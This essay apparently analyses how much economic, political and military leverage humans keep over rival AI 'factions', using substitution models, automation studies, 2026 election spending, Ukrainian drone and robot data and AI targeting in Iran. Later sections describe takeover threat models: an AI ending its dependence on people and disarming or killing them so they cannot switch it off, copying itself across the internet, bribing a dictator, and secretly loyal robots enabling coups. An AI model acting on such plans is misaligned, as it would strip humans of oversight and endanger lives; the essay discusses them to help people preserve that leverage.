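The value of human work to an AI faction depends on how fast the AI grows and on how easily it can replace people. Economists measure the second with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). Let A be the amount of work AI does and H the amount humans do. The constant-elasticity formula for their combined output is

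output = (A^ρ + H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is very large, A and H simply add up, and the two are perfect substitutes. When σ is close to zero, output depends on whichever is scarcer, as the number of pairs of shoes depends on whether there are fewer left shoes or right ones. If workers and machines each earn what one more unit of their work would add, humans receive the share

1 / (1 + (A/H)^ρ).

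Suppose AI and humans start out equal, and AI then doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its original size, while humans stay the same. The table shows what happens to the human share. It also shows how much output would disappear if all humans stopped working after the tenth doubling. (At σ = 1 the formula above breaks down, and output is the square root of A × H.)

| Elasticity σ | Human share at the start | After five doublings | After ten doublings | Output lost if all humans then left |
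|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 3% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |

AI grows equally fast in every row, but after ten doublings the human share ranges from 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent. The last column is 1 − θ, the most that the AI in Mohseni's model would give up for human cooperation.

The strong position humans hold in the bottom row probably would not last. At an elasticity of 0.5, making AI 1,024 times as large only doubles total output, because there is too little human work to go with it. AI would therefore gain enormously from learning to do that work itself, and after that the bottom row would no longer describe the economy.

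### Ten doublings in years

Computing power is the easiest part of AI growth to measure. Korinek and Suh cite Moore's law, the pattern in which the performance of leading computer chips has doubled about every two years for sixty years. They also cite the computing power that developers put into the most advanced AI systems, which doubled roughly every six months over the decade before 2024. Ten doublings would take twenty years at the first rate and five at the second.

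An AI faction's strength depends on more than its computing power. Better software gets more out of each chip, so a faction could grow stronger without buying more chips. But a thousand times as many chips would not let it mine a thousand times as much copper or build power stations a thousand times as fast. It also matters who owns the chips. If two rival factions both double their computing power, the balance between them stays the same, but both gain on humans who are not adding any.

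The example starts when AI and humans are equal, but it is also unclear when that would happen. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. To catch up, computers would need about 16 more doublings if a brain is at the low end of that range and 23 if it is at the high end. That would take 32 to 46 years at the pace of Moore's law, or 8 to 12 years at the faster rate.

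However, this comparison assumes that an AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. AI has apparently sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold while using computation equal to a tiny fraction of humanity's total brainpower, so it must need far less for some work, though it may need more for other work. Any estimate of when AI will equal humanity that is based on computing power alone could easily be wrong by decades.

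### When few human tasks remain

Korinek and Suh apply the constant-elasticity formula more realistically by dividing work into many small tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes in tasks that machines can do, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5 in the simulations. As AI improves, machines become able to do more of the tasks.

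Suppose there are 1,024 machines for every worker, and a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do. The model then gives these human shares of income:

| Tasks that machines can do | Human share of income |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 97% | 49% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

Most of the fall in wages comes very late. People could do well while AI took over nine tenths of their tasks, then lose almost everything as it took over the rest. Wages collapse because the same number of people compete for fewer tasks.

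Humans as a whole can have leverage even when their wages are low. Even when machines can do 99.9 percent of tasks, output in the model drops to zero if every human stops working, because nobody does the remaining 0.1 percent. But if 99 out of every 100 people stopped, output would fall by only about 9 percent. An AI faction in this position would need some human workers but have little need for any particular one, so it could make an agreement with one person in a hundred and ignore the rest.

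The last tasks to be automated might require skills that few people have and others can't learn quickly, so those few could ask for a lot. In a version of their model where workers differ in skill, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group of workers may earn ever-higher wages while automation sharply lowers the value of everyone else's work.

They also simulate four possible futures. In the first, the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. In the second, machines take over every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines take over the last tasks. In the third, machines take over every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, machines take over many tasks quickly, but some very hard ones remain. Wages collapse at first and start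 to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make human work scarce again.

These results depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the building of machines. Automation makes human work less scarce, and more machines make it scarcer. With the numbers used in the simulations, faster automation raises wage growth as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by less than 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, wages eventually fall to what a machine earns.

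Limited natural resources make the outlook worse. If 10 percent of all income goes to land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the first scenario, and human work stops being scarce after 25 years. Each new machine has fewer resources to work with, so the economy cannot build machines fast enough to keep up with automation.

### What work is worth once AI can do all of it

Restrepo studies where such an economy ends up. He assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as is probably true of producing energy, moving goods and keeping order. He calls other work *supplementary*, with examples including hospitality, crafts and literature.

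In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. They may also keep some supplementary work to themselves. In either case, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing power worth $30, they cannot earn more than $30 an hour. Let Q be all the computing power in the economy and C the amount it would take to replace all human work. Labour's share of income is then at most

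C / (Q + C).

C stays fixed while Q grows, so the share goes to zero, as it does for perfect substitutes in the first table. Restrepo proves that the economy ends up there whatever the elasticity was at the start, as long as his two assumptions hold.

Workers' total earnings never fall below what they were before AI. If they did, workers could set up a separate economy without AI and earn their old wages there. But Restrepo points out that this argument fails if production also needs other limited resources, because the separate economy would have to compete with AI for them.

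Many economists expect people to keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or make 10 repairs, and a person can produce one design or make one repair. Each repair takes the AI as long as 10 designs. A person who makes a repair frees up that time, so the person's hour is worth up to 10 designs to the AI, even though the person could have produced only one. The economics writer Noah Smith argues on these grounds that most people could keep well-paid work as long as the total amount of AI is limited.

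Mohseni discusses Smith's argument and an exception Smith himself notes, which is that people need land, food and energy that an AI might use to run more computers. If the resources that support a person for an hour could run the AI for 12 minutes, they would be worth 20 designs to it, twice the value of the repair. An AI that cared only about designs would then do better without the person, even though they could still trade.

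Comparative advantage also doesn't imply that AI will leave whole areas of essential work to people. If AI did leave that work to people, its part of the economy would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size and held back everything else. Restrepo concludes that AI would take on that work too, although people might also keep doing it.

Comparative advantage shows only that human work has some value. To be swing allies, humans would still need a way to stop a faction from taking the resources they live on.

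### Repairing AI after a failure

Humans could remain useful in emergencies even if AI did all the everyday work. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing families of AI systems, called lineages. All copies in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. Humans then restore some copies and may favour those that have helped people.

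Helping people leaves a copy with fewer resources for spreading. The AIs in the model don't plan or bargain, and the types that spread fastest become the most common. If humans restore only helpful copies and the AI cannot repair itself, a lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. Having every copy help protects a lineage from this, but it may then grow slowly in normal times. The most successful lineages therefore contain both helpful and unhelpful copies.

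Let p be the chance of a failure in each training cycle, c the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping, and a the AI's ability to repair itself as a fraction of humans' ability to repair it. If humans always know which copies have helped and offer no other reward, the fraction of copies that help settles at

p/c − (1 − p) × a,

or at zero if this is negative. When p is 2 percent and c is 10 percent, 20 percent of copies help as long as the AI cannot repair itself at all. None do once a reaches about 0.2. Helping people thus stops being worthwhile while humans are still five times as good at repairs as the AI is.

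Humans also have to reward the right copies. With the same numbers and no self-repair, helping disappears unless humans judge correctly more than about 86 percent of the time. A lineage gains an advantage only if humans treat it better than its rivals, much as a swing ally has to be willing to choose between factions. Making humanity as a whole richer or more capable is not enough, because the lineage's rivals benefit equally.

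Growth alone can remove an AI's incentive to help people. If humans can make only a limited number of repairs, each copy gets less help as the number of copies rises. If an AI's ability to repair itself started at 0.02 of the human level, a tenfold increase in its population would raise that ratio to 0.2, even if it got no better at repairs. The incentive can also vanish suddenly. A lineage that can invest in its own repair systems does best to put everything into either those systems or helping people, whichever gives it more protection for the same resources. A small improvement in the systems can therefore make it stop helping people altogether.

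Humans may not survive even when some copies keep helping. In one set of 1,000 simulations, where at least 32 percent of copies had to help, humans reached lasting growth within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs. The runs began identically and differed only in when failures happened. But in the model, AI that cannot repair itself at all cannot drive humans to extinction, because its own numbers collapse as humans become too few to restore it.

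Lo and Zhao also find that humans may stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. In their model, this happens through natural selection among people, which takes generations, so it seems less relevant to the next few decades. Governments could pay for the checking long before then. The finding about self-repair is more worrying, since AI developers already have commercial reasons to build systems that recover from failures without human help.

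### Courting voters in 2026

AI companies also need permission to build. In the United States, a data centre usually needs land, electricity and approval from local officials, and voters can sometimes block it directly. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states in November 2026. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

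AI-focused super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on election campaigns, spent $72.3 million on the same elections. Groups that oppose most AI regulation spent about $27.9 million of this. Their main network received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The other $44.4 million came from groups that want stricter rules for AI developers or less political power for the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit on that side.

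The president of one leading AI developer and the company behind another were therefore paying to persuade the same voters to support opposite policies. This is probably the closest thing so far to rival AI factions courting humans, but those paying were all people or organisations run by people. They wanted votes because human governments could restrict their businesses.

The money had mixed results. The network that opposed regulation lost all three competitive general-election races it entered and finished with more than $20 million unspent. The network that Anthropic funded did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. Two groups campaigning against the industry's influence targeted 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money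 from the effect of the swing to Democrats.

The ballot measures were a clearer use of voters' power, since nobody had to persuade a politician first. But a company that one town turns away can try another town or state. Forty towns that refuse separately would have a chokepoint only if they controlled something scarce, such as the best connections to the electricity grid, or if states or the national government adopted the same restrictions everywhere.

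### Ownership and votes without labour

Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mohseni uses this as an example of a partnership that ended when the stronger side no longer needed the weaker one. Unlike horses, humans own property and have political rights, so they might live well even after their work has lost its value.

Ownership keeps its value in the economic models. If land and minerals receive 10 percent of all income in Korinek and Suh's model, their owners keep that share however much of the work machines do, and it becomes a very large amount as the economy grows. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. He suggests sharing that income through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing what it earns. People who own neither land nor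 computers would depend on such policies.

But both models take property rights for granted. A company pays rent because courts can order it to and the people who enforce their orders are stronger than the company. An AI faction that could seize human land or other property without serious consequences would have no such reason to pay for it.

Automation could also weaken voters, without any change to election laws, if their political power depends partly on their labour being needed. Mohseni cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that people keep bargaining power in politics and the labour market while they remain indispensable. He also cites the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who think that states have served their people's interests partly because they needed those people's labour and intelligence.

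Retired people who no longer work still depend on workers and officials to pay their pensions and count their votes. Most of those workers and officials have parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them a reason to continue. An AI that took over their jobs might have no comparable reason. Votes would matter to a faction without owners only if the elected government could still act against it, for example by cutting off its electricity.

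Voters can therefore ask for the most while AI developers still need their permission and labour. A law giving every citizen a share of the income from data centres would be much easier to enforce on companies that still need workers and building permits than on an AI faction that needs neither. To know how much time is left, governments would have to track both what AI can do and, as Mohseni recommends, how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power.

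## What humans add to military strength, and how fast it shrinks

An AI faction that no longer needed human workers might still want human help in a war. People could fight for it or operate, supply and repair its machines. They could also deny its rival something it needs, such as power for a data centre, a shipment of chips or access to a network.

Humans' ability to deny a rival the use of its infrastructure may stay valuable after machines take over the fighting and repairs. A soldier is useful only until a robot can do the same job more cheaply, but the damage that someone at a power station can do depends on how much the rival relies on that station. Better robots don't change this unless they guard the station or replace it.

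Suppose two AI factions are equally strong and the decisiveness of the war is 4. If humans add 2 percent of total strength as fighters, their choice of side changes a faction's chance of winning by 8 percentage points. If the same humans could not fight but could shut down 15 percent of either faction's strength, the faction they favoured would win about 66 percent of the time, about 31 points more often than if they favoured its rival. They would have to hurt one faction and spare the other, because a worldwide blackout that weakened both equally would leave the odds unchanged.

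### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence on how far machines have replaced soldiers. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports Ukrainian figures that attribute about 70 percent of Russia's casualties in September 2026 to drones (32,739 of 46,230). The percentage is approximate because the drone count comes from the defence ministry and the total from the General Staff. Ukrainian units also have a reason to claim as many hits as they can, because verified hits earn points they can exchange for equipment, though the ministry requires a video of every strike.

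The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), gives a higher figure, but it measures drones' share of all battlefield strikes. Both figures can be right, since many strikes hit equipment or miss.

Monthly Russian casualties from Ukrainian drones fluctuated between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The Unmanned Systems Forces, one branch of the Ukrainian military, then reported a sharp increase, from 13,468 Russian soldiers hit in September to 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026).

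These drones have changed how soldiers kill one another, but most still need a human pilot. They also depend on the weather. *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces' daily count fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russia attacked under fog.

Ground robots come closer to replacing soldiers. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports that robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 25,143 in August, with the monthly number doubling about every four months. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) concludes from such figures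 that the robots mainly take over labour and add little firepower.

One robot can often do the transport work of several soldiers, but people still plan its missions, make the decisions and repair it in the field, according to The Defense Post. Training an operator can take a few months, and The Strategist reports that some brigades cannot spare soldiers for that long.

Suppose 120 soldiers carry supplies to the front. If one robot does the work of four soldiers, 30 robots could replace them all. If each robot needs its own operator, and one mechanic can look after three robots, the army still needs 40 people. That is two thirds fewer, but no supplies would arrive if those 40 people left. An AI faction in this position would need fewer humans but would still have to keep some of them on its side.

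Soldiers may also have to take over again when robots are lost. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's own count is only 3,213 since 2022, so the size of the losses is uncertain.

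A few robots have fought without soldiers beside them. In late 2025, a robot with a machine gun held a Ukrainian position for 45 days, though humans had to maintain and reload it every 48 hours, according to Robot Today. In a later attack, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers towards Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks a later attempt might succeed because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

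Robot infantry is harder to build than robot transport. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that navigating a battlefield takes a huge amount of computing power. An army can put the computers inside the robot, which makes it more expensive, or keep them elsewhere and rely on a radio link that the enemy can attack. An advanced AI faction might have better software and cheaper chips, so this obstacle may not last.

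The number of robots available also limits how fast they can replace soldiers. Ukraine planned to field more than 50,000 ground robots in 2026. An employee of a robot manufacturer told Asia Times that replacing most frontline positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 a year. If production doubled every year, Ukraine would reach the higher figure in two years, though it would also need operators and tactics for that many armed robots.

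### AI targeting in the war on Iran

AI has also sped up the choice of targets. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

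The speed of the campaign shows that AI can make military planners much more productive, but not that it could have run the campaign without them. Faster targeting can still reduce what human judgement adds, even if a person approves every strike. Ten people working around the clock for a day could have spent about 14 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets. If an army doesn't add reviewers as its AI proposes more targets, human approval may become a formality.

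### Why rulers have needed other people

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders has limited what rulers can do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that AI could remove this limit.

The leaders of a military coup have to convince the rest of the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will support whoever seems to be winning. A small part of the army can therefore take power if the rest does nothing. The new rulers then need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread.

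Elected leaders who try to escape legal limits on their power also need help from officials who will carry out their orders, and they have to offer supporters some justification. In the United States, they would find it very hard to get soldiers to break the law, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

AI systems could replace the officials, and robots could eventually replace the soldiers. Davidson thinks current law might allow a government to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. A coup could succeed with only 10 percent of the robots secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis.

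The same change would weaken humans in a contest between AI factions. A faction that needs human soldiers has to give them a reason to fight, and they can ask for pay, protection or a say in what happens after the war. A faction whose machines can do all the fighting and administration does not have to offer any of this.

An AI faction might stop recruiting humans while they could still add to its strength, because people can leak plans, refuse orders or change sides, as the Praetorian Guard did. Suppose a human army would normally raise a faction's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, but there is a 5 percent chance that it would change sides and lower that chance by 50 points. The expected loss from betrayal is 2.5 points, which is more than the army would add, so the faction is better off without it.

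Davidson's argument about soldiers assumes robots that can fully replace them, which the robots in Ukraine cannot yet do. Replacing officials would mostly take software, so the check they provide could disappear earlier. Until robots can do all the fighting, human forces might still intervene against a faction, so it would have reason to care what they did, though it might pay them only to stay out of the way.

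### When humans can only threaten damage

Once an AI needs nothing from humans, their only remaining leverage in Mohseni's model is γ, the fraction of its full output that they would destroy if talks failed. An AI that does not care about people will then accept a deal that leaves them at least as well off as before AI only if

share of resources humans need < γ.

If humans need 10 percent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and they could destroy 15 percent of the AI's output, the AI would rather give them 10 percent than suffer the damage. If they could destroy only 5 percent, it would rather accept the damage.

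The table shows what happens as the AI grows if humans can always destroy 15 units of output.

| AI's full output | Fraction humans can destroy | Share they need if they use resources no better than before | Share they need if their efficiency grows with the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 400 | 3.8% | 10% | 2.5% |

In the third column, humans lose their protection before the AI has doubled in size. In the last column they keep it, because they can live equally well on a smaller and smaller share. But Mohseni points out that people will always need some land, food and energy, so their efficiency can't rise forever. If the AI keeps growing after human efficiency stops rising, humans must also become able to do more damage to stay protected.

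Even when the condition holds, an AI with enough bargaining power may give humans less than they need. It would also be better off without humans. An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but one that only fears what humans might destroy has a reason to disarm them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe an AI that wants above all to preserve itself. It might first end its dependence on humans and then make sure they could never switch it off, in the extreme case by killing them. The paper argues that deals hold when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, as with two countries that could destroy each other with nuclear weapons. If one side found a reliable way to destroy the other first, the deal would no longer be safe.

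Humans would therefore need a threat that could survive a surprise attack. If they could destroy 15 percent of an AI's output, but the AI could disable four fifths of their means of doing so before they reacted, they could threaten only 3 percent.

### Cutting off the electricity

AI factions with different goals would still share some weaknesses. They all run on computers, which need electricity. People lived without electricity for thousands of years, so some have suggested that humans could defeat every AI at once by shutting off the power everywhere.

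This would be a desperate measure. The world had about a billion people in 1800, compared with more than 8 billion today, and modern cities need electricity to pump water, run hospitals and keep food from spoiling, so an AI might reasonably doubt that humans would carry out the threat. Cutting the power only to data centres would harm people much less, but nearly every country would have to take part, because an AI could move to any country that left its data centres running.

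AIs would also have time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI with strong hacking skills could copy itself onto computers across the internet, which would make it much harder to switch off. A very persuasive AI could offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help. It would still depend on human industry but would need to win over only the people in charge.

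An AI that could build and guard its own power supply would escape the threat more completely. Bengio and colleagues expect this to require robots that are as dexterous and common as people. Robots that replaced the AI's human workers could therefore also leave humans much less able to cut off its supplies. That ability may outlast the need for human soldiers by only a few years if the same factories can produce robots that fight, build power stations and guard them.

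Humans could still threaten an AI that had secured only part of its power supply. An AI with secure power for a tenth of its computers could survive a blackout and rebuild, so humans could no longer destroy it by cutting the power. But they could still reduce its output by nine tenths while the blackout lasted, and the AI would give up a good deal to avoid that. It would have good reason to bargain until most of its power supply was secure.

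Withholding chips works more slowly than cutting electricity. A data centre without power stops once its backup supply runs out, but one without new chips can keep running until its existing chips wear out. A ban on chip deliveries would therefore matter little in a month-long war. In a rivalry that lasted for years, humans could determine which faction grew faster by supplying one and not the other.

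### When attack is easier than defence

An alliance with a strong AI faction might not keep humans safe even if the faction kept its word. Bengio and colleagues consider a world with both rogue superintelligences and friendly ones under human control. They argue that attack may be much easier than defence, in which case a single rogue AI could do immense damage despite the friendly ones.

In their example, a rogue AI secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus and then releases it. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, which could take months or years. Many people could die in that time, and the attacker could release more viruses.

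Even a very good defence may fail against repeated attacks. If a friendly AI stopped 90 percent of attacks, and each attack succeeded or failed independently, it would have only about a 35 percent chance of stopping ten in a row. If one successful attack were enough to kill the humans it was defending, they would probably not survive all ten.

Biological weapons endanger humans more than their AI ally, because a virus that kills people doesn't harm computers. If human help were about to decide a war, the rival faction would have a reason to attack the humans first. The AI ally would lose only what the humans contributed, so it might not do much to protect them.

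A friendly AI could also deter attacks on humans by threatening to destroy the attacker's data centres. This would work if the attacker had a lot to lose and expected to be identified, but it would work less well against a faction already losing the war. Humans could reduce their dependence on their ally by preparing defences, such as stocks of protective masks and factories that can switch quickly to making vaccines.

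If attack is easier than defence, a few people might be able to disable power lines or cooling systems that an AI could not fully guard, which would raise γ. But an AI could search for weaknesses faster than people and spread its computers over many sites. Humans cannot make spare copies of themselves, so they would probably lose more than the AI if both sides found attack easy.

### Signs that the human contribution is falling

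Some of the relevant changes are already measurable. The table gives recent observations and results that would suggest that armies need people less.

| What to watch | Recent observation | Sign of a smaller human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Time an armed robot can hold a position without people | 48 hours between services | Robots that last for weeks or service one another |
| Share of ground-robot tasks that are combat | 2 percent in one Ukrainian brigade | A large share, with few soldiers nearby |
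| Response to the loss of supply robots | Soldiers reportedly return to supply runs | New robots arrive and soldiers stay away |
| Drone hits in fog | 36 percent fewer than the day before | Little or no drop |
| Human approval of targets that AI proposes | A person reportedly makes the final decision | Reviewers almost never reject a target, or armies stop using them |

The number of people, including mechanics and suppliers, needed to keep 100 robots working for a month would be a better measure of an army's dependence on humans than its number of robots. An army that doubled both its robots and its operators would be larger but no less dependent on people.

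Davidson's argument is also a reason to track who can command the machines. If military robots obeyed orders only when several independent officials approved them, those officials could still refuse. If the robots obeyed one person or one AI, human soldiers would have lost their veto, even with many still in uniform.

Mohseni advises preserving the human ability to inflict losses on AI. To know whether people still have that ability, governments would have to track how much of the world's AI computing power runs on electricity that people can cut off, and how long it could run without people. They could measure part of this by disconnecting a large data centre from the grid in a planned exercise and recording how much of its work continued and for how long.
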